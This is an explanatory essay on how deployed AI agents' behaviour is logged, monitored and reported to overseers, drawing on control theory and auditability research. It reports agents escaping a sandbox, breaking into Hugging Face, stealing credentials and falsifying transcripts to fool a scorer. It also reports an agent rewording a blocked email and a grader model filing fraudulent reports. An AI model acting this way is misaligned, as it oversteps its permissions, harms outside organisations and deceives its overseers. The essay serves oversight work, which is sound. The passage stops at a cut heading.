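# Recording and reporting the behaviour of AI systems for those who must check it

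## Who checks a deployed AI system, and what they depend on

Overseeing a deployed AI system means finding out what it does, comparing that with the rules it must follow, and intervening when it breaks them. The rules may come from company policy, law or ethics. The people responsible hardly ever watch the system at work, since an AI system in an office may handle hundreds of tasks a day. They rely instead on software records and reports from other people, and they miss any behaviour that appears in neither.

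*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, divides oversight into auditing a model before deployment, monitoring its behaviour in use, and investigating incidents afterwards. Monitoring and investigation both need a record of what the system did. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI systems will behave as intended, and cites recent incidents, including the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

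### An office agent that sends an email

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a company's AI system reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient complains that the email disclosed something it should not have. The company has to work out what happened, whether the system broke a rule, and who or what was responsible.

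Nian and colleagues then add that the system had tried to send a different email before this one, and a policy check had blocked it. The system retried with altered text, and a human approved the second attempt. Someone who sees only the database query and the sent email cannot tell whether the system was doing a routine task or had reworded its message until it got past the check.

The system in this story is an *agent*, meaning an AI system that acts through tools, for instance by running commands, sending messages or making payments. Its core is a language model, which by itself only produces text. The software around the model is the *harness*. When the model's output contains a request for a customer's file, the harness runs the query and puts the result into the model's context. When the output contains a finished email and an instruction to send it, the harness passes both to the mail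 server. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats evaluating an agent as evaluating the harness and model together. This makes sense because the same model in another company's harness may have different tools, wider permissions and no policy check.

A *log* is a list of events in time order, recorded as they happen. The office agent's log might read: 09:14, database query; 09:15, send blocked; 09:16, second draft awaiting approval; 09:21, approved and sent. A *transcript* is the full text of one run, including the inputs, the tool calls and their results, and the model's reasoning if it was kept. The log has one line for the database query, while the transcript includes the address and payment history that the query returned. *Behavioural record* is a broader term for everything anyone kept about what the agent received, did and caused, including the mail server's own copy of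 the message.

A model's *chain of thought* is the reasoning text it writes before it answers or acts. In the office case, a line about rewording the message to avoid the check might settle the awkward question, but the chain of thought might not contain one. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, see promise in reading it for signs of intent to misbehave, but say that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed. OpenAI, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), expects models to become harder to monitor this way as they get more intelligent.

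A *monitor* is a program or model that reads behavioural records and raises alerts. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that using a second language model as the monitor is now common. The second model reviews the agent's tool calls and outputs, its chain of thought, or both. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies as the things to detect. The retry in the office could be any of these, so a monitor might flag it for a person to look at before the email is sent.

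### The controllers, from nearest to farthest

A *controller* here is a person or body that can check a system's behaviour and then correct, restrict or stop it. The word has a different meaning in data-protection law. The の terms *provider* and *deployer* follow EU law. The provider develops an AI system or places it on the market, and the deployer uses it under its own authority. In the office case, the deployer is the company that holds the customer records.

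| Controller | What it can do | What it sees first-hand |
|---|---|---|
| User | Refuse an approval, cancel a task, stop using the agent | Its own request, any draft put up for approval, the agent's closing message |
| Deployer | Change the agent's permissions, switch it off | Its own database and mail server, and whatever its harness keeps |
| Provider | Change or withdraw the model, close an account | Text going into and out of the model, where the provider runs it |
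| Auditor | Test the system, report findings | Results of its own tests, and the files it gets access to |
| Regulator | Set standards, certify, penalise | Little beyond its own inspections |
| Court | Decide who is liable, impose penalties | The evidence that the parties bring |
| Public | Complain, campaign, vote | The effects, usually one person at a time |

Auditors and the public fit the definition loosely, since they usually have to persuade somebody else to act.

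Whoever runs an AI model can normally see the most of what it does. Chan argues in *Visibility into AI Agents* that this is true of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which can usually access all of an agent's inputs and outputs. (Chan calls these companies deployers; in the EU's terms they are providers.) But Chan notes that privacy concerns may keep a company from using this access. The company also loses it when users run an agent on their own hardware or on rented machines. Logging and monitoring are then up to the user, who may not bother or may be the one misusing the agent. Outsiders can do some of the checking. A bank, for example, could require a digital signature that identifies the agent before letting it in.

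Even a provider's own staff see little of an AI system's behaviour first-hand. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes AI monitors as now the main form of oversight for the agents that developers run internally. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers, from probes on a model's internal activations to automated investigation, followed by a human response that relies on what those layers pass on. monika_j and Hobbhahn want independent evaluators to work inside the developer and test its safety claims, and have announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

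The public depends on what others publish about an AI system. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) studies a Dutch city that keeps a public register of its algorithms, with 18 in use and 2 retired. One entry covers Avola, a rule-based tool that helps caseworkers decide who qualifies for welfare benefits. It lists the datasets, the caseworkers' role, the laws that the tool applies and the complaints procedure. Through interviews, surveys and mapping workshops with eight people (municipal staff, ombudsmen and members of civil society organisations), the researchers identified hazards that the register alone did not reveal, including the inability to contest a wrongful decision. Such a register describes a tool in general, but an applicant with a grievance needs to know what happened in one case. The participants also differed in power, because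 the city must cooperate when an ombudsman investigates, while a civil society organisation has no formal authority and has to influence someone who does.

### Oversight as a feedback loop

*Engineering a Safer World* (2011), by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, offers a way to describe all of these relations together. It treats safety as a problem of control rather than of reliable parts. Its accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), and the hazard analysis based on it, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), both start from a loop in which a controller sends commands to a process and gets measurements back. The controller chooses its next command using its *process model*, which is its picture of the process's current state and how that state can change.

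Leveson gives four conditions for control: a goal, a means of acting, a means of observing, and a process model. A thermostat meets them with a set temperature, a heater, a sensor, and a model that holds little more than the latest reading. For the deployer of the office agent, the goal is that no email discloses protected customer data. The deployer acts through permissions and the off switch, and observes through the log, the monitor's alerts and incoming complaints. The process model is whatever the manager in charge currently believes about the agent. If the observations stop, the manager will go on using that model even though it is out of date.

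Many of Leveson's accident cases involve people who acted on a false picture of the system's state. The captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* thought the doors were closed when he ordered the ship to leave its mooring. In several major accidents, including Three Mile Island, operators commanded a valve to move and their panel wrongly indicated that it had. The indicator was wired to the valve's electrical power, and nothing measured the valve's position. Anthropic gives a similar example for AI agents, in which a flight-booking agent's transcript may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. An office log assembled from the agent's closing messages would have the same defect as the valve indicator.

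A wrong picture of the system produces wrong commands, which Leveson sorts into four types. The office deployer could make any of these mistakes. It could give an unsafe command, such as widening the agent's access to customer files because the log looks clean. It could fail to give a necessary one, leaving the agent running while the complaint sits in a general inbox. It could act at the wrong time, or stop acting too soon, for instance by lifting a suspension before anyone has found the cause. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) says timing and duration are likely to be especially hard to get right, because an AI system can work much faster than the humans controlling it. If the office agent sends one email a minute over an eight-hour day, a delay of four working days means 1,920 more emails.

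The loops also form a hierarchy, in which a deployer controls the agent, a regulator controls the deployer, and the regulator answers to a legislature. Higher levels send down policies, standards and penalties, and receive status reports, audits and incident reports. Every level needs its own process model, but the models are less detailed at higher levels. In Leveson's example, the head of a global oil company has a much less detailed model of each refinery than that refinery's manager does, but needs a broader view of safety across the company. Similarly, a regulator does not need the office agent's individual emails, but does need to know how often agents of this kind disclose customer data and whether deployers notice. It will learn that mostly from deployers, providers and people who complain.

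Information travels slowly up such a structure, and standards can take years to change. Leveson writes that the common answer is to delegate responsibility to lower levels, which get their information sooner. Fast and slow feedback can also be used together. In a public water supply, a chlorine reading gives a quick hint of contamination, and a laboratory sample gives a more accurate result later. In much the same way, a monitor's alert gives a quick hint of a problem with an AI system, and a full reading of the transcript gives a more accurate picture later.

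None of this guarantees that anyone looks. A typing error in a data tape for a launch vehicle's control software led to the loss of a Milstar satellite. Each developer thought someone else was testing the software with the actual tape, and nobody was. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, add that drawing the control structure can expose flaws, such as controllers without the feedback they need, or feedback that goes to people who can't act on it. The office case has both flaws, because the recipient knows about the leak but can't switch the system off, and the company, which can, doesn't know about the leak until the recipient writes in. An arrow on the diagram also doesn't mean that anyone will send the information, or that it will be accurate.

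It is unsettled how far the method applies to AI. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) leaves open whether STAMP's tools need changing for systems that people specify through examples rather than step by step. Barrett and colleagues analysed only a simple loop with a human controller, left out regulators and management, and call the method's application to far more capable systems an open question. The part that matters for record-keeping is the more modest claim that a controller acts on its picture of the system, and something has to keep that picture accurate. That claim looks safe however the system acquired its behaviour.

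### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Nian and colleagues distinguish accountability, auditability and auditing, which discussions of oversight often conflate. *Accountability* is the goal, which a company reaches when someone examining the agent's conduct can establish whether it followed the rules and, if it did not, who or what was to blame. *Auditability* is a property of a system that produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for that judgement. *Auditing* is the process of reconstructing the agent's behaviour, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility.

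Even excellent auditors can only work with evidence that exists. If the office harness never recorded the blocked first email and no other copy survives, they cannot recover it later. Nian and colleagues' central claim is therefore that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, which they break down into five conditions for a defensible verdict. Winter (2026) argues similarly in *Suspicious Minds* that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability. Auditability does not guarantee accountability, however, because a company may keep immaculate records that never reach anyone with the power to act. Chan warns that information alone is not enough to reduce risks.

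Nian and colleagues argue that good dashboards do not make a company's AI system auditable, because a dashboard can show prompts and tool names and still omit who approved an action, or leave the record open to silent editing. They also answer the view that blocking bad actions matters more. Blocking prevents harm at the time, but somebody still has to explain why one email was blocked and account for another that was approved. Better-behaved models do not remove the need for auditability either, because failures also arise from tools, changing outside services and human approvals. Nian and colleagues call even a perfectly aligned model unauditable in a poorly instrumented system, which follows from the definition of auditability because good behaviour does not by itself produce a record.

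### Why testing before release is not enough

Thorough testing before release helps, but later records are still needed because a test covers only a sample of a system's behaviour. Anthropic notes that agents behave differently from run to run, so an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials will pass three in a row only about 42% of the time. Rare faults are even harder to catch. Suppose the office agent discloses something forbidden in one email out of every thousand. A test of 200 emails will show no leak about 82% of the time (0.999 to the power of 200), yet an agent sending 480 emails a day will leak about once every two days.

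The office may also be running a combination of model and tools that nobody tested. Chan points out that new safety problems can emerge when users give a system new tools. A provider cannot test every harness that a customer might build. UK AISI reports that frontier models are increasingly able to recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. This makes a clean test result weaker evidence of how a system behaves in ordinary use.

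The recipient's complaint is about one email. Even an exact failure rate would not show whether that email broke the rule, what the policy check had blocked a few minutes earlier, or who approved the second draft.

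## How unreported behaviour defeats oversight

The manager in the office case might never learn about the blocked first email, for several reasons. The harness might not have recorded it, or might have recorded it in a log that nobody opens. An employee might have noticed it and told only a colleague. The agent's closing message might describe the one approved email and omit the earlier attempt. Each of these would leave the manager with a false impression of the agent, but they need different remedies. For example, better logging doesn't help if nobody reads the log.

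### Four points at which information gets lost

When nobody records an agent's bad behaviour, the controller sees the same record that good behaviour would have left. If the office manager then gives the agent more access because the log is clean, nothing inside the company will correct that mistake. If anyone ever discovers the gap in the log, it will be through a complaint from outside the company or a copy on someone else's server.

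If nobody reads a record, the controller is left with the same false belief, though anyone who reads the record later can disprove it. The controller usually does nothing, and the agent keeps its permissions. This failure is easy to recognise afterwards because the event is discovered so long after it happened. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, describes a model that made an unauthorised payment from someone else's cryptocurrency wallet on 26 June 2026. OpenAI discovered the payment in September, although the model's chain of thought at the time had included the question of whether it had permission.

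Sometimes a person does read the record but doesn't pass on what it shows. The people who can shut the system down then make decisions that look sensible given what they know, such as restarting it after a repair. A later review tends to reveal that somebody already knew about the problem. In September 2026 outside researchers reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software developers' wiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the agents rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, and that OpenAI acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode. In a statement carried by Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had considered the episode similar to misbehaviour it had already made public,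 and that the field had no clear standard for reporting such things.

A report can also fail to reach the right people within the organisation that receives it. *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026) describes a complaint by the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese. OpenAI's agents had broken into a government health data portal in June. According to Albanese, the company discovered the break-in in August and disclosed it on 10 September by emailing a general government inbox.

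An incomplete or false report is in one respect worse than silence, because the controller acts on it with confidence. A manager who reads "one email sent, with approval" may defend the agent against the customer's complaint, and can discover the error only by comparing the report with another source. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the evaluation group METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. In 25 of them the agent both overreached and deceived, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None involved effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence in logs. METR collected these cases because they were bad, so the proportions do not represent agents in general. The cases do show that an agent's summary can mislead a careful reader even when the log is intact.

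Losses at each stage of recording and reporting multiply. Suppose a company records 90% of its agents' misbehaviour, someone reads half of those records, 60% of what they notice reaches a person who can act, and 90% of those reports are accurate. If the losses are independent, the person in charge gets a correct account of about 24% of the misbehaviour (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9). Perfect recording would raise that to 27%, while reading every record would raise it to 49%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a company that leaves many records unread would gain little by paying for more storage.

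### The break-in at Hugging Face, date by date

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must turn a given software flaw into a working attack. The agents ran in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) with no direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, an OpenAI-hosted package server that could reach the internet. OpenAI had left off several of its usual safeguards to see the models' full ability.

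METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, covers what the agents did from 7 to 13 July, but not OpenAI's investigation process. The account below of who at OpenAI knew what therefore relies on the company's own statements, mostly in the technical report it published on 26 August.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Who knew at the time | Decision open |
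|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April | First known file written by an agent to the package server | Nobody, as far as OpenAI's account shows | Ask why agents could write there |
| About 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the server | An internal team that saw message-board use and forbidden internet access | Pause the training runs, alert security |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning of the research network | On-call responders | Stop the evaluation |
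| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken over the server | Security leaders, who did not grasp the role of the message board | Investigate the agents as well as the server |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resumed | The same leaders | Keep them stopped |
| 8–13 July | Agents got out again and broke into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI | None, without an alert |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in | Everyone, but OpenAI did not know its own part | Search OpenAI's logs for Hugging Face |
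| 19 July | A security tool flagged odd use of server credentials | OpenAI's responders | Stop all runs |
| 20 July | The two companies compared evidence | Both | Contain the damage, tell the public |

OpenAI's narrative begins on 8 May, with an agent whose spreadsheet task depended on files it could not reach, but a list of events at the end of the same report dates the first stray file to 20 April. One odd file was little reason to act. By 12 May, however, an agent had left a message asking others for a missing file, and anyone who opened it would have seen that supposedly isolated agents were trying to make contact. The server kept the files, so the failure was in not reading them. A conventional security alarm was unlikely to go off, because the agents were using a shared login that OpenAI had given them.

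In late May, 46 days before the break-in, an internal team observed an agent using the message board and saw instances of internet access that the rules forbade. OpenAI does not say whom the team told, but the people running the July response did not know what the message board meant, so either the observation never reached them or it reached them without its importance being clear.

According to OpenAI, the internal research model that later drove the attack was trained while the message board and the unintended internet access existed. The company later analysed one contributing training run and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply during training. A pause in May might also have kept the model from practising such communication.

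The alert of 27 June is harder to classify as a failure of reporting. Responders traced the network scanning to an ExploitGym run and worked out that agents were using the package server as an improvised message board and to move across the network. They then advised that the run did not need to be stopped. So the behaviour had been recorded, and people who could recommend a halt knew about it. They may not have known about the forbidden internet access in May, or that agents had gained administrator control of the server the evening before. OpenAI does not say whether they knew of either. On the available facts, the advice looks at least partly like a misjudgement, which more reporting alone would not fix.

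The agents kept control of the server for another week. Late on 4 July their traffic overloaded it, and responders discovered the takeover while restoring it. The steps they took were competent. They took the server offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route the agents had used and, on 6 July, reported the flaw to the server's maker. But OpenAI says the message board and its significance "were not apparent" to the leaders in charge, even though responders had identified a message board eight days earlier. The software vendor received its report within a day, while a finding from OpenAI's own on-call staff had apparently not reached the level above them in a week.

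Without that information, the leaders treated the matter as a compromised server, and rebuilding the server seemed to resolve it. The rebuild also wiped the message board, the most visible sign of the agents' behaviour on the live system. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. In Leveson's control loop terms, OpenAI stopped a corrective action too soon because its process model was wrong. Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, so the repair lasted about a day at most. By that afternoon they had a new message board.

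Roughly 1,200 agents used it over the following days, by METR's count, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own commands on 41 of its servers, took credentials and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI calculates that they went from a first foothold to administrator-level access across several systems in under 13 hours. METR concludes that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the test scored them. They hoped to fool the scorer, and had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated.

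All of this was easy to interpret. In one chain of thought that OpenAI later published, an agent described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" and then weighed that against solving its task, but no monitor was reading its reasoning.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its own data. OpenAI's logs already contained the answer to a much bigger question, but nobody had yet had a reason to look for it.

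The first alert that led to a response came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and concerned a separate set of actions against OpenAI's own infrastructure. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool itself, and gained full control of one of the underlying machines. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had saved on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own clean-up, and that the name of OpenAI's package server had appeared in its investigation. Each company had part of the evidence, and once they shared it, they established the link in less than a day.

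OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the activity to the public on 21 July. It credited its security team with discovering the activity internally, and mentioned neither the late-May observation nor the June alert. OpenAI called the findings preliminary and promised a fuller report, and its staff may not yet have connected the earlier signals. But a regulator who read only the July statement would have concluded that OpenAI detected the activity at the first opportunity, although the August documents show at least three earlier opportunities.

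### The monitors that were not running

OpenAI already had tools for reading chains of thought, but it explains in its technical report that these efforts had focused mainly on the internal use of coding agents "rather than research workloads". In a shorter account from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI adds that the monitors covered a significant majority of internal coding use and many of the training runs for frontier models, but did not run on the evaluations in this incident.

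The choice left coverage lowest where OpenAI had removed other safeguards and was asking models to attack things. It was understandable, because coding agents work on the company's real software, while a sandboxed evaluation looks like a safe place to let a model try anything. If many training runs had monitors, then either the runs that produced the first message board in May had none, or a monitor checked them and missed the board. OpenAI does not make clear which happened, and the two failures would need different fixes.

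OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring, had it been running, would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have checked this estimate, but the timing alone makes it plausible. The new message board appeared about two and a half days before agents first extracted data from a Hugging Face server, and the agents were writing openly about what they were doing.

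The estimate probably overstates the monitor's effectiveness, however, because OpenAI acknowledges that it used hindsight from its investigation to improve the monitor's ability to detect this kind of behaviour. Alerting staff also does not ensure that they stop a run. On 27 June staff received an alert, understood much of it and let the run continue. OpenAI has since set deadlines after which responders must pause a suspect run, which addresses that weakness more directly than a better monitor would.

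The two August documents differ slightly on how much blame this deserves. The technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the shorter post says they "should have".

### What the later search of the logs found

The investigation turned up other incidents, and OpenAI began a wider review of its agents' past activity. On 28 July OpenAI reported a small number of cases in which models had used other people's exposed credentials on outside services. By mid-September the company had found roughly two dozen incidents of undesirable behaviour, a person briefed on the matter told Seetharaman and colleagues. It had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). By mid-October its public disclosure page described 19 incidents. These figures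 count different things (incidents, organisations warned, published write-ups), so they do not form a single trend, but they make the July account look badly incomplete.

Forlini found that most of the 19 incidents dated from May or June and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one that OpenAI rated critical, a model bypassed the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Its chain of thought contained repeated questions about whether this was ethical. The automated grader scoring the task marked some of the responses incorrect and others correct, but it did not consistently flag the behaviour, and no warning resulted. In the most recent case, on 6 October, the model that misbehaved was itself a grader, and it tried to upload fraudulent reports about what it had found.

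Seetharaman and colleagues report that agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users, which the agents could access because OpenAI trains its models partly on anonymised user data. OpenAI had most of the images taken down but declined to say when the agents had posted them or whether they showed real people.

Outsiders found many of the incidents before OpenAI did. Transluce, a nonprofit research group, linked OpenAI's agents to a failed attempt to hack a US Department of Education website and to the evasion of controls at an Australian health statistics agency. *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) adds the University of New Mexico to the list of targets and describes signs that some agents were still active in September, well after OpenAI had begun tightening its controls. This may be the most worrying finding for oversight, because a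 review of old logs cannot catch what agents do while the review is under way.

Anthropic, Google and Meta, like OpenAI, had unread records. They found similar behaviour by their own agents after the Hugging Face incident prompted them to look.

The scale of the search helps to explain the delay. OpenAI is working through roughly 50 petabytes of data, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). Even if only one byte in a thousand were text, a person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 63,000 years. Because OpenAI had recorded so much, and could often reconstruct its agents' reasoning months later, the information was probably lost mostly after it was recorded. OpenAI has still added sensors to its research machines since then, to catch behaviour that the old ones might miss.

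Accounts differ on whether OpenAI investigated as thoroughly as it could. Reuters had earlier reported that OpenAI's lawyers discouraged the Hugging Face investigators from widening their inquiry to other incidents, and two people familiar with the inquiry described it to Seetharaman and colleagues as locked down and shaped by lawyers. OpenAI denies that its lawyers discouraged deeper investigation. IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that the company also maintains that Hugging Face is still the most severe case it has identified. The review is expected to take months, so that claim covers only what OpenAI had examined by the start of October.

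On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. The framework is voluntary. Tyler Johnston of the watchdog group the Midas Project told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover these events.

### Weak isolation and training as the rival explanation

Coverage of the August reports differed on what had gone wrong. Axios emphasised the missed warnings in its headline, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). CyberScoop led with OpenAI's conclusion that the incident was a failure of alignment (the models pursued things nobody wanted) as much as of security. On that view, the missed warnings were secondary, and the agents attacked Hugging Face because OpenAI had trained them in a way that rewarded cheating, set them impossible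 tasks and put them in a sandbox with security flaws.

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was thus about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. METR also traces the cheating mostly to agents that had unintentionally been given an impossible task. According to OpenAI's measurements, using ChatGPT's instructions and harness (the software around the model) could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during the test more than a hundredfold. A sandbox without a way out would have prevented the break-in even if nobody had reported anything. Better reporting alone could not have ensured this, since staff would still have had to act on the reports.

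However, the explanation from training is also partly about reporting, because training is a feedback loop too. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, argues that a scoring program that fails to detect cheating "pays out anyway", which makes the cheating more likely next time. OpenAI describes one such case, in which an agent broke into the place where a reference program was stored, copied it, and earned a high reward based on a false report of success.

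Isolation also depended on what staff knew. OpenAI repaired its sandbox between 5 and 6 July by closing the route that responders had found, but the repair lasted about a day. If the responders had understood that hundreds of agents were looking for any way out and sharing what they learned, patching one route would have seemed a poor reason to restart.

Training and isolation explain why the agents attacked better than the lost information does, but the lost information better explains why OpenAI let them continue for six weeks after its own staff had seen the warning signs. Which was the main cause depends on which would have been easier to get right beforehand. Building a flawless sandbox is very hard, and OpenAI had tested and validated this one before the agents escaped. Passing on what the internal team saw in May would have been easier, since it would have taken only one message to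 the right person.

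## Working out which facts a rule requires

A manager who reads every line of the office agent's log may still be unable to tell whether the agent broke a rule, because the log may lack a fact the rule depends on. The log's designer therefore has to start from the rules and work out which facts would show whether the agent followed each one.

### The five parts of a verdict

Nian and colleagues work backwards from what an auditor should be able to conclude. They write a finished verdict as a list of five items, V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), and attach a condition to each.

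| Item | Condition | Auditor's question | How the office could fail it |
|---|---|---|---|
| s, the action | Action recoverability | What happened? | The log shows a database query but not whose file came back |
| c, the context | Lifecycle coverage | In what circumstances? | The log omits the blocked first email |
| ν, the policy verdict | Policy checkability | Did the action comply? | Nothing shows whether the email contained customer data |
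| r, the responsible party | Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | The approval entry has no name |
| σ, the protection of the record | Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | An administrator can edit the log unnoticed |

A system can meet some of these conditions and fail others, so Nian and colleagues measure coverage (the share of actions that appear in the record) separately from fidelity (the share of each action's necessary details that the record keeps). If the office harness logs all 1,000 tool calls in a week but keeps only two of the eight details needed to reconstruct each call, its coverage is 100% and its fidelity is 25%.

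The conditions also depend on one another. If anyone could have edited the log, meeting the other four conditions is worth little, and an auditor can't check a policy against actions that the log omits. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that where people and AI systems work together, a log of inputs, outputs and tool calls is not enough to establish responsibility, because it may not show who had authority, whether anyone exercised oversight, or who made the final decision.

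Nian and colleagues have not formally proved that five conditions are enough, and they have not yet used them in a complete audit of a deployed system. The five still work well as a checklist, since a complaint like the one about the office email raises every question in the table.

### One rule, word by word

Suppose the company's rule is "no customer data leaves without prior approval". Almost every word in it calls for a fact on record.

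Because the rule refers to "customer data", the log must show what each outgoing message contained, or at least whether it included anything from a customer's file. The word "leaves" means the log must also show the recipient and whether that recipient is outside the company. Data can leave by routes other than email. The office agent queries an outside service before it drafts anything, and if that query includes a customer's name, customer data has already left the company.

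"Prior" requires a reliable order of events. If the approval and the sending both happened at 09:21, a log accurate only to the minute can't show which came first. "Approval" requires an entry for the decision, the name of the person who made it, evidence that this person was entitled to make it, and an identifier for the exact text approved. Without the identifier, an employee's approval of a harmless draft could be mistaken for approval of a different one.

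Arfelt, Basin and Debois, in *Monitoring the GDPR*, turn legal rules into formulas that a program can check against a log. They first identify the action that triggers a requirement and the action that the requirement demands, then state how the two must relate in time. In their notation, the office rule looks roughly like this:

`send(text, recipient) AND outside(recipient) AND customer_data(text) IMPLIES ONCE (EXISTS person. approve(person, text) AND entitled(person))`

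ONCE means "at some point up to now". The formula also lists the fields the record needs, because everything named in it must come from the record. Here are three short logs to check against it.

| Log entries | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 09:16:02, draft 2 held, contains customer data; 09:21:10, authorised employee approves draft 2; 09:21:15, draft 2 sent to outside address | Comply | The approval covers the same text and came first |
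| 09:16:02, draft 2 held, contains customer data; 09:21:10, authorised employee approves draft 2; 09:21:15, draft 3 sent to outside address, contains customer data | Violate | Nobody approved draft 3 |
| 09:16:02, draft held, contains customer data; 09:21:10, authorised employee approves draft; 09:21:15, email sent to outside address | Undecidable | The email may or may not be the approved draft |

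The undecidable log is missing only the draft numbers. It looks reassuring at a glance because it records a draft, an approval and a sending in the right order.

The "violate" verdict also depends on an assumption, which is that the log contains every approval. If managers sometimes approve emails by phone, draft 3 could have been approved without an entry, and a checker can't tell from the log whether the rule was violated.

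### Why more logging may not help

Nian and colleagues state the general point as a proposition. If a field needed to decide a policy is missing from every entry that could bear on that policy, the policy is undecidable from the log, however many events the log contains. The proof takes a few lines, and they concede that the result isn't deep, but it has serious consequences. A harness that writes 60,000 entries a day will write about 22 million in a year, and if none of them links an approval to a text, nobody can use them to determine whether any disputed email followed the approval rule.

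*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) gives a more general version. If two runs produce the same observations but only one complies with the rule, no checker that uses only those observations can be right about both. A log designer can therefore test whether a field is needed by leaving it blank, filling it in two plausible ways, and seeing whether the verdict changes. In some cases the missing field won't matter. For example, an email to a colleague in the next room complies with the office rule whatever it contains, so checking that email doesn't require the data category.

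Missing fields are common. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) ran recorded agent behaviour from public benchmarks through MonPoly, a program that checks logs against formulas like the one above. Their rules required an earlier approval for risky actions such as deletions, payments and outgoing messages, but the runs from AgentDojo, one of the benchmarks, contained no approval entries. MonPoly treated each missing entry as an approval that never happened, so in effect it flagged every risky type of action. It raised an alarm on 36 of 123 ordinary runs (29.3%), and on 79.2% of the ordinary banking runs, where moving money was part of the job. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would have reached the same verdicts.

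A checker with three verdicts would have correctly returned "undecidable" for those runs, though that verdict is less convenient. In a run from another collection, the log did contain a confirmation before a deletion, and the same approach correctly raised no alarm.

A record can also include a required field but have the wrong value in it. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) turns four principles of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, into checks on an agent's events. The record labels each event with the kinds of personal data it carries and the purposes it serves. Only the application's own consent mechanism, such as an opt-in form, can create a consent entry. If a customer writes in the chat that they agreed to marketing yesterday, the system stores that as text, not as consent.

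The labels for kinds of data come from software that scans the messages, and its errors carry through to the verdicts. With perfect labels, the checks missed none of the violations in the tests. When Kahani and colleagues removed 10% of the labels at random, the checks missed up to 12% of violations, depending on the case and the principle. When they removed 50%, the checks missed up to 60%. Even with correct labels, people can disagree about what counts as a violation. The researchers asked a language model to judge the same conversations from the text of the law, and its judgements matched their own test for violations in every erasure case but in only 71% of consent cases. They attribute the mismatch to real ambiguity about when the law requires consent.

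### What can settle a rule, and when

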